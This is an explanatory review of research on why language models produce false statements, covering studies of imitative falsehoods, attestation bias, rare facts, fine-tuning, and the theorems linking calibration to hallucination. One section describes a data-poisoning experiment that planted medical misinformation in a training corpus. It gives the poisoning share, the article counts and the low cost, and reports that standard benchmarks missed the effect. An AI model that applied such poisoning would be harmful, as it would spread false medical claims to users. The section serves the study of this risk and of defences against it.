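In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied falsehoods that models may have picked up from people. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the training text, so that training encourages it. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643, and the model had failed to learn multiplication.

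On the 817 questions about common misconceptions, the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements 58% of the time. A person with internet access did so 94% of the time. Answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, but only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were usually less truthful, which was the most widely discussed result. The largest model in the GPT-Neo family, which here includes GPT-J, was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models match their training text more closely, including its myths.

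Small models did better partly because they often gave true but useless answers. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which removed that advantage, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also lowered GPT-3's score. They tried draft questions on its largest version and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without this filter. However, the GPT-Neo models, which were not used for filtering, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. But they never counted how often the misconceptions appeared in the training text. One can reasonably infer that the models copied them, and *Inverse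 Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, makes the same inference.

The finding about size did not hold as a general rule. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as model size increased to a certain point, then rose. That point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family. Scores did not fall in Phi and Qwen3, two families trained on carefully selected text.

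The turning points are imprecise because most families have only a few models. Amin estimates the Pythia family's turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, with a range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model's 12 billion. Newer families also differ from older ones in more than their training text. The TruthfulQA questions have been public since 2021, so newer training text may include them and their answers, which would raise scores without making models more truthful in general.

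A model can also learn misconceptions from fiction and accurate text. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Both the stories and an accurate article about them would make that answer more likely. Similarly, a book that describes the bad luck from breaking a mirror as a superstition would make a model more likely to state it as fact. Removing every false statement from the training text would therefore not remove all of these errors.

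### Statements affirmed regardless of the premise

Training text can also lead a model to ignore the text it is given. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three models a premise and asked whether a second statement followed from it. They then randomly replaced the verb phrase in each premise, so that the correct answer was usually no. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas. A manual check found that the second statement still followed in 9.6% of cases. A wrong "yes" is unfaithful to the premise even if the second statement is true.

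LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely, respectively, to answer "yes" wrongly when they had separately judged the second statement to be true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias because they take that judgement as a sign that the training text contains the statement. LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so post-training cannot be the only cause.

The weak point is how McKenna and colleagues judged whether a model had been trained on a statement. They could not search the training text, so they relied on the models' own answers. A model that tends to answer yes to anything that sounds plausible will do so in both tests, whether or not it was trained on the statement.

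Another of their experiments makes memory a more convincing explanation. They replaced the names in valid inferences with others of the same type, so a sentence about India exporting rice might become one about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples. The inferences were still valid, but GPT-3.5 recognized only 66.5% of them with obscure names and 55.3% with common ones, down from 92.3% with the original names. If the model had relied only on the meaning of the verbs, changing the names should have made little difference.

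The models also answered "yes" more often when the premise used a rarer verb phrase than the second statement. This shortcut often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply, as "sprint" implies "run". With placeholders instead of names, wrong answers were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely when the premise had the rarer phrase. For this test, McKenna and colleagues took word frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books, which is only a rough substitute for the models' training text.

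The effect of attestation bias varies by model and test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the main test's questions where the bias favours the correct answer and 10.8 on those where it favours the wrong one. On an older test, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

### Training pairs that say more than their source

Some models learn from pairs of texts, such as an article and its summary. If the summary contains details that the article does not support, the model learns to add details of its own.

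The BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used are an example. The summarization systems learned to produce each article's opening sentence from the rest. Suppose the opening sentence gives the year of an election and the rest does not. To reduce its cross-entropy, the system has to give a high probability to a year that is not in its input. It may then add a year when it summarizes another article, whether or not it has learned the right one.

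Maynez and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because annotators found unsupported material about as often in the journalists' sentences as in the systems' summaries. The journalists knew the facts they added, but most of the systems' additions were wrong. Accurate training text can therefore teach a system to invent things. However, all of the systems were trained on journalists' sentences like these, so the similar rates don't show how the systems would have behaved if trained on summaries that stuck to the article.

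### What frequency counts cannot show

A correlation between a model's accuracy and the number of relevant documents does not show that the model learned its answers from those documents. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five large collections of text and found that the questions ranked in nearly the same order in each, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from a collection that a model never saw would therefore predict its accuracy almost as well. Well-known subjects also appear in more varied wording and alongside more related facts, either of which could help a model learn them. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues removed relevant documents and trained a new model, which did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

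The number of relevant documents in the training text also can't be used to identify which individual answers are false. The largest BLOOM model was right about a quarter of the time on questions with about 10 relevant documents, and it was still often wrong on questions with 10,000.

For understanding hallucination, the main limitation of the studies of rare facts is that they measure only accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched one on their list, so "I don't know" scored the same as an invented name. Their results show which facts a model is likely to lack, but not how often it makes something up when it lacks them.

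## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test whether a property of the training text causes errors by changing that property, training a model on the altered text and measuring how its errors change. Retraining a leading model for every comparison would be too expensive, so these experiments mostly use small models, short fine-tuning runs or invented text.

### Synthetic biographies

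Researchers who train models on invented text often use short biographies of fictional people, a method that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li developed in 2023. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used it to track how a model with 44 million parameters learns. A program gave each person a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. It then wrote each biography by choosing a sentence template for each attribute, filling in the details and shuffling the sentences.

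This avoids several problems with ordinary text. The researchers know which statements are true and how often the model has seen each one. No fact follows from another, so the model can't work out someone's birthplace from the rest of the biography. Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on each person's attributes with templates they had not used for that person in training, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

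They compared the model with an ideal one that knows how common each birthplace is but nothing about individuals. The ideal model's average penalty is the entropy of the birthplaces,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of people born in place $v$. With 100 equally common birthplaces, $H$ is ln 100, or about 4.61. If the real model's penalty is lower than this, it has learned something about particular people.

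The real model reached this baseline quickly, then stayed there for a long time before it began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues traced the delay to attention, the part of the network that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When they restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

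When the model started to learn about the people in its training text, it also started to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers about people who were not in it. Pretraining does not directly penalize these guesses. For a person who is not in the training text, the best a model can do is match the baseline by spreading its probability over all the birthplaces. The model was less confident about these people than about those it had seen, so its probabilities still carried some information about which answers to trust.

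Synthetic biographies leave out much of what real text contains. Real facts are connected, so a person's name may hint at where they were born. Real sources also disagree, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reproduces in part by giving 1,000 of its 2,000 invented people a second biography that contradicts the first. The templates for synthetic biographies also have no sentences stating that someone's birthplace is unknown. These experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but the size of its effect may be very different in a large model trained on the web.

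### Facts that appear only once

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests a theorem of Kalai and Vempala by varying the share of singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Under the theorem, a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of singletons minus the model's miscalibration. The hallucination rate here is the share of false statements among those the model generates without being asked a question.

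Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were rows from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can produce a false row by joining pieces of true ones. To control the share of singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), they gave each fact a random number of copies and drew 10,000 rows from the result. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

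The direction of the result agrees with the theorem, but the experiment changed more than the number of singletons. Every training set had the same number of rows, so a set with fewer singletons generally also had fewer different films, which gave the program less to learn and fewer pieces to mix up.

Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on synthetic biographies. The share of biographies that were singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across training sets. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again produced fewer hallucinations.

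They also tried to reduce hallucination without changing the share of singletons, by making the model overconfident about some of its facts. In a T5-Small run with 27.65% singletons, they repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The timing mattered, and the effect depended on the type of model:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
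|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | Little or no change | Fewer hallucinations | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations | Little or no change |

Miao and Kearns therefore recommend late repetition for models built like T5 and early repetition for models built like GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots.

Even where repetition worked, it probably did more to change which facts the model generated than to correct its errors. Miao and Kearns suggest that the repeated examples shift the model's probability toward facts it has learned well, so it generates uncertain ones less often. This helps when the prompt leaves the choice of facts open, but not when a user asks about a particular obscure person. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its error rate after the intervention settled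 at about its earlier level, whereas without the intervention it kept falling slowly. In the bigram models, repeating the entire training set changed nothing, because those models depend only on relative frequencies.

### Common facts that displace rare ones

Zhang and colleagues studied knowledge overshadowing, in which one part of a prompt causes a model to overlook another. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on pairs of statements that shared most of their tokens. An English equivalent would be "Happy New" leading to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leading to "Day", but the training text used random tokens instead of words. No training statement paired a prompt with the wrong ending.

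They measured how often a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, where it is wrong, and divided this by how often it gave the same ending to the common prompt, where it is right. The result, $R$, increased with the logarithm of three quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

$P$ is how many times more often the common statement appears than the rare one. $L$ is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer", so $L$ is 7 if each word is one token. $S$ is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, raising the ratio of common to rare statements from 5:1 to 50:1 adds as much to $R$ as raising it from 10:1 to 100:1.

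The researchers changed one quantity at a time, so the experiment is good evidence that an imbalance in frequency can cause false output even when all the training text is true. They then used the fitted law to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%.

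The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without bound and a model can't give the wrong ending more than 100% of the time. The finding that larger models make more of these errors also calls for caution. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger BLOOM models correctly answered more questions about rare facts, though the study measured overall accuracy and not how often a common answer displaced a rare one. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on at most about 20 million tokens, which is very little for a model with 13 billion parameters.

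The results suggest that repeating some facts can cause errors about others that share their wording. Repeating a rare fact should make it easier to recall, but it also makes the fact more frequent relative to others with similar wording. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes false answers to the same kind of imbalance. It proposes using reinforcement learning during pretraining to lower the probability the model gives to likely falsehoods, as well as to raise the probability of rare facts.

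### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

The example answers used in fine-tuning can contain facts the model has not learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such answers made Google's PaLM 2-S hallucinate more. They used real facts because they worried that made-up ones might give different results.

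To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of the answers was correct, they classified the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

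The effect depended on how long training lasted. After 5 to 10 rounds through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to its test score. After 50 rounds, it had learned everything in the set, and the unknown facts had become harmful. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts had an accuracy of 95.6% after 5 to 10 rounds and 55.8% after 50 on questions that the base model had always answered correctly.

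A simple formula fitted to the results describes the trend:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. If half of the facts in the set are unknown, learning them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. This agrees with the measured fall from 43.0% early in training to 38.8% at the end.

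Zucchet and colleagues saw much faster damage. When they fine-tuned their small model on new people, it lost most of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the fine-tuning text helped only partly. They reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network with no attention, which suggests that new facts overwrite old ones where the network stores them.

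In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They define a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

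To find the cause, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. A million realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million random identifiers reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, making the names less realistic shrank the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, then 2.1.

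Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that stores each place under a list of numbers, its key. In their simplified model, one training step on a new place $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place $h$ by

$$\delta_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the keys of the two places. The vectors $u_y$ and $u_{a_j}$ represent answer $y$ and the new place's correct answer, and $\bar u_j$ is the average over the answers the model currently predicts. The angle brackets measure how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece too, because the two names have similar keys. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan and does little damage.

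An older, rival explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because the damage spread to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning set. The results with random identifiers are evidence against it, since the identifiers exposed the model to just as many unknown facts. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model could already answer, and a model more willing to guess would often still get those right. Fine-tuning could both overwrite old facts and encourage a model to invent answers when it doesn't know them.

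If overwriting is the problem, developers can reduce it while still teaching the model new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. The loss of known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. On ordinary instruction data, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The method helps preserve facts the model has already learned, but it does not train the model how to respond when it lacks the answer.

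Gekhman and colleagues tried another remedy, replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results for a set with half its facts unknown, recalculated as shares of all test questions:

| Answer to unknown facts in training | Stage | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | Late | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
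| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Late | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but the model also gave fewer correct ones. More than a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

Reinforcement learning can also teach models falsehoods. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that models' recall of false statements from their own rewarded reasoning rose by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for similar statements that received no reward.

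### Planted misinformation

Data-poisoning experiments deliberately add false text to the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues put AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. They needed 2,000 articles to do this, and it increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

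TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. That figure may include errors the model would have made anyway. The planted text did not noticeably lower scores on standard tests, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

So little text may have been enough because a tiny share of the whole corpus can be a much larger share of its text on one subject. The researchers did not carry out a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, but they estimated that it would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate.

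The experiment shows that false training text can cause false output. Removing such text should therefore prevent some errors, but not those that arise from true text. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the poisoning team works, describes a different defence, a program that compares a model's output with a database of medical relationships. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, but it checks the answer after the model has written it, so the response no longer comes from a single pass.

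### Rewriting facts and adding refusals

Developers can also repeat a rare fact in different words. Zucchet and colleagues note that varied wording helps a model learn the fact rather than just one sentence about it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called EntiGraph, in which one model rewrites a small set of documents in many ways and another trains on the result. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of rewritten text, so each further gain required much more text. Rewriting can also introduce new falsehoods. The researchers checked 150 sentences by hand and found that about half were subjective and nearly all the rest were true, but they warned that harder source material could produce more errors.

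*It's All Training* (2026) describes rewriting an entire training corpus. The French company PleIAs and its academic partners divided 58,698 Wikipedia articles into passages and used models to generate questions and answers about each passage, 100 times over. They trained models with 56 million to 13 billion parameters on the result, with no separate post-training.

To isolate the effect of the text, they trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their training data. The one trained on the rewritten corpus scored 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended tasks than those trained on ordinary Wikipedia or educational documents, even after the other two had post-training. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from repetition, because the new corpus also contained questions, reasoning and other tasks. The models still did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge,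 much of which lies outside the chosen articles. Rewriting can therefore make selected rare facts common in the training data, but the model will still lack facts that were not selected.

The corpus also included refusals, corrections and hedged answers for such cases. These were the targets in 20% of the question-and-answer examples. Without them, every question in the training text would have had a confident answer, and the model would have learned to always give one.

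The researchers also asked models to describe people and other subjects in open-ended answers, and measured what share of the claims was true. Their models did better than models trained on web text, which the researchers attribute partly to their models declining to invent claims about unfamiliar subjects. The reasoning passages in the corpus, which mark some steps as certain and others as uncertain, may have helped too. A 600-million-parameter model trained without those passages scored 9.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, although its recall of facts barely changed.

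## Statistical proofs that fitting text well produces false statements

A model can produce false statements even if it learns from error-free text and fits that text very well. Several mathematical results explain why, and some set a minimum on how many false statements the model will produce. They build on the problem of estimating how much of a source remains unseen after sampling it, a problem much older than language models.

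### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose someone draws ten sentences at random from a huge collection of true statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give the birthdays of three other people. The missing mass is the probability that the next sentence will give a birthday that is not yet in the sample. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the number of draws, which here is 3/10, or 30%.

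This works because each of the three singletons would have been new to a reader who had seen only the other nine sentences, while the sentences about Einstein and Curie would not. Three of the ten draws would therefore have been new, so the eleventh should have about a 30% chance of being new. An estimate from a single small sample can still be far off. A formula that Kalai and colleagues use gives no guarantee for ten draws, but for a million it puts the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability.

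The estimate divides the three singletons by the ten sentences, which gives 30%. Dividing by the five people would give 60%. The papers below often refer loosely to the share of facts that appear once, but their formulas divide by the number of mentions.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives two reasons why even a very large collection of text may contain many singletons. Developers remove duplicate documents from training text, and in many collections a constant share of the entities appears exactly once however large the collection grows. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because these entities can make up a shrinking share of all mentions even if their share of entities stays constant.

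### From missing mass to false statements

In that paper, Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without a prompt. Each training document contains at most one statement of the relevant kind, and all of these statements are true. They are also arbitrary, like a statement of what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule would let anyone work out. Arithmetic doesn't count, since a model could learn the rules.

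Two assumptions do most of the work:

- **Facts are sparse.** Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- **Unseen statements are alike.** Given the training text, every statement that is missing from it is equally likely to be true. For the strongest version of the result, each must also have the same expected frequency in the source.

If 30% of the training statements are singletons, about 30% of what the source produces next will be statements that are not in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 30% of its probability to such statements. Almost all of them are false, and nothing in the training text distinguishes the few true ones, so almost all of that 30% goes to false statements.

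Calibration here applies to whole statements. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability $z$. The model is calibrated if their average probability in the source is also $z$, for every $z$. Miscalibration measures how much probability one would have to move to make this so. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton share} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

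The hallucination rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. $|F|$ is the number of true statements, $|H|$ is the number of false statements, and $n$ is the number of training documents. If there are a million false statements for every true one and a hundred million training documents, the last two terms are only 0.0003 and 0.0007.

The sum of hallucination and miscalibration must be at least about as large as the singleton share. A program that only repeats its training sentences never hallucinates, but it is miscalibrated by about the missing mass, because it gives no probability to true statements it hasn't seen.

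Nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate from these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that divides a probability equal to the singleton share evenly among all unseen statements, and the rest evenly among the seen ones. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton share. They acknowledge it would be useless as a language model.

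### Generating valid text is harder than recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues later found a more general argument, which also covers prompts, abstentions and errors other than arbitrary facts. It compares writing text with a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a given text is a valid output. The definitions are:

- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of plausible texts. It consists of the valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and the errors $\mathcal{E}$, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are how many there are of each.
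- $p$ is the distribution of the training text. It contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$.
- $\hat p$ is the model, and $\text{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$ is the probability that it generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate on the yes-or-no task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the test texts come from $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model accepts a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise.
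- $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the model accepts, and $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$. This is a form of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the source.

The theorem, which holds for any model, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

In a toy example with invented figures, a source states the birthdays of 100 people equally often, so there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 possible errors (364 wrong dates for each person). A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements its correct probability, 1/100. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads the 1/100 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/36,500.

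That is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects every date for these 20 people, including the right one. It wrongly rejects 20% of the valid test texts and accepts no errors, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ 0.10. It accepts only the 80 statements it has learned, which have a total probability of 0.80 in both the model and the source, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random date is occasionally right.

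The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the yes-or-no task separately. The first is accepting an error $x$. Each such error has probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of appearing in the test, so it adds that much to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. But the model accepted it because $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds more than twice as much to $\text{err}$.

The other part of the bound comes from the texts that the model rejects. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of these texts. Each valid text in $\mathcal{B}$ adds $p(x)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, so twice their total contribution is $p(\mathcal{B})$. The model gives $\mathcal{B}$ a probability of at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta$, because a gap above the threshold implies an equal gap below it. Valid texts account for very little of this probability, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$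 of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The model must therefore give errors in $\mathcal{B}$ a probability of at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

If a model cannot distinguish certain true statements from false ones, it cannot generate the true ones as often as the source does without also generating some of the false ones.

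The comparison also covers models that fail for reasons other than missing facts. A trigram model, a standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. When it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", with either "her mind" or "his mind", its prediction depends only on "out of". Those words are the same in both sentences, so more training text would not help it distinguish the valid ending. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time.

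### Why pretraining makes δ small

The theorem would matter little if $\delta$ were usually large. To see why pretraining tends to shrink it, multiply the model's probability for every text in $\mathcal{T}$ by a number $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p) - p(\mathcal{T})\ln s + \ln\!\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal{T})\big)$$

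and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, whose size is exactly $\delta$. If the model gives these texts a total probability of 0.85 and the source gives them 0.80, making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the cross-entropy. A model with a nonzero $\delta$ therefore still has an easy improvement available. Pretraining should find it, provided that the network can make roughly this adjustment and that training runs for long enough.

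The model in the toy example could avoid errors by never mentioning the 20 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. It would give the statements about the other 80 people a probability of 1/80 each. Its error rate would be 0, and $\delta$ would rise to 0.20, which cancels the minimum. But it would give zero probability to a fifth of the source's statements, so its cross-entropy would be infinite.

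A small $\delta$ is easy to achieve. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0 and is almost always wrong. Developers can check whether $\delta$ is small by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above the threshold to training texts and to its own outputs.

### The minimum for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues combine this theorem with the Good-Turing estimate. Each prompt $c$ asks for one person's birthday. The correct date is equally likely to be any of 365 and has no connection with anyone else's. The training text contains $N$ examples, each of which answers a prompt with the correct date or with "I don't know". A singleton is a prompt that exactly one example answers with a date, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability, every training method produces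 a model with

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

$|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to a prompt, here 364. The 2 is the number of valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unlucky sample. The error rate is the share of wrong dates among all the model's responses, including abstentions, when each prompt appears as often as it does in the training text.

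They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most

$$\text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{|\mathcal{E}_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

The table shows both results for a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$:

| Training examples, N | No model can have a lower error rate than | Some calibrated model has an error rate of at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 0% (no information) | 24.1% |
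| 10<sup>6</sup> | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With a million examples, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only about 8%, because the allowance for an unlucky sample subtracts almost 12 percentage points. With ten billion, that allowance is close to zero and the minimum is about 19%. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the formula gives no useful minimum.

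The main step of the proof is to imagine that the correct dates for the unseen people are chosen only after training has finished. This changes nothing, because the training method had no information about them. Suppose the model accepts $k$ of the 365 dates for such a person. The chance that it rejects the correct date is $1 - k/365$, and the expected share of wrong dates it accepts is $k/365$. Half of the test consists of valid answers and half of errors, so the expected error rate is

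$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{365}\right) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{k}{365} = \tfrac12$$

whatever $k$ is. On people it has not seen, the model does no better on the yes-or-no task than a coin toss. Twice $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The formula applies even if the training text contains many abstentions. The calibrated model in the proof abstains on an unseen person exactly as often as the source does and names a random date the rest of the time. For national capitals, which training text mentions repeatedly, the singleton rate is close to zero and so is the minimum. This is consistent with how rarely models get capitals wrong.

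The 20% figure is an illustration, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure the rate for birthdays in any real training text. In the best test so far, Miao and Kearns used synthetic biographies and film data and found that hallucination rose with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data.

### Innovation in place of calibration

Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* shows that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, which links calibration to hallucination, giving up calibration prevents hallucination only if the model never says anything new. The paper's innovation rate is the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The framework treats all training statements as true, so a model that hallucinates must have a positive innovation rate.

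Conversely, suppose the model assigns some probability to a statement that is not in the training data. If there are at most $K$ facts and $|U|$ unseen statements, all equally likely to be true, the chance that it is true is at most $K/|U|$. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that chance is at most one in a million. The model therefore almost certainly assigns some probability to a falsehood.

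The same reasoning yields a rate. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{100\,K}{|U|}\right)$$

With the figures above, at least 99.99% of what the model adds to its training data is false. The formula doesn't include calibration. Concentrating on a few unseen statements doesn't help, since the model cannot distinguish the true ones.

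Unlike the earlier minimum, the innovation result does not weaken as the training data grow. Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's minimum does weaken, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. However, the innovation result starts from the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't predict how much a model will innovate. The corresponding minimum in terms of missing mass is smaller by a factor of $K + 1$, which makes it negligible if there are many facts.

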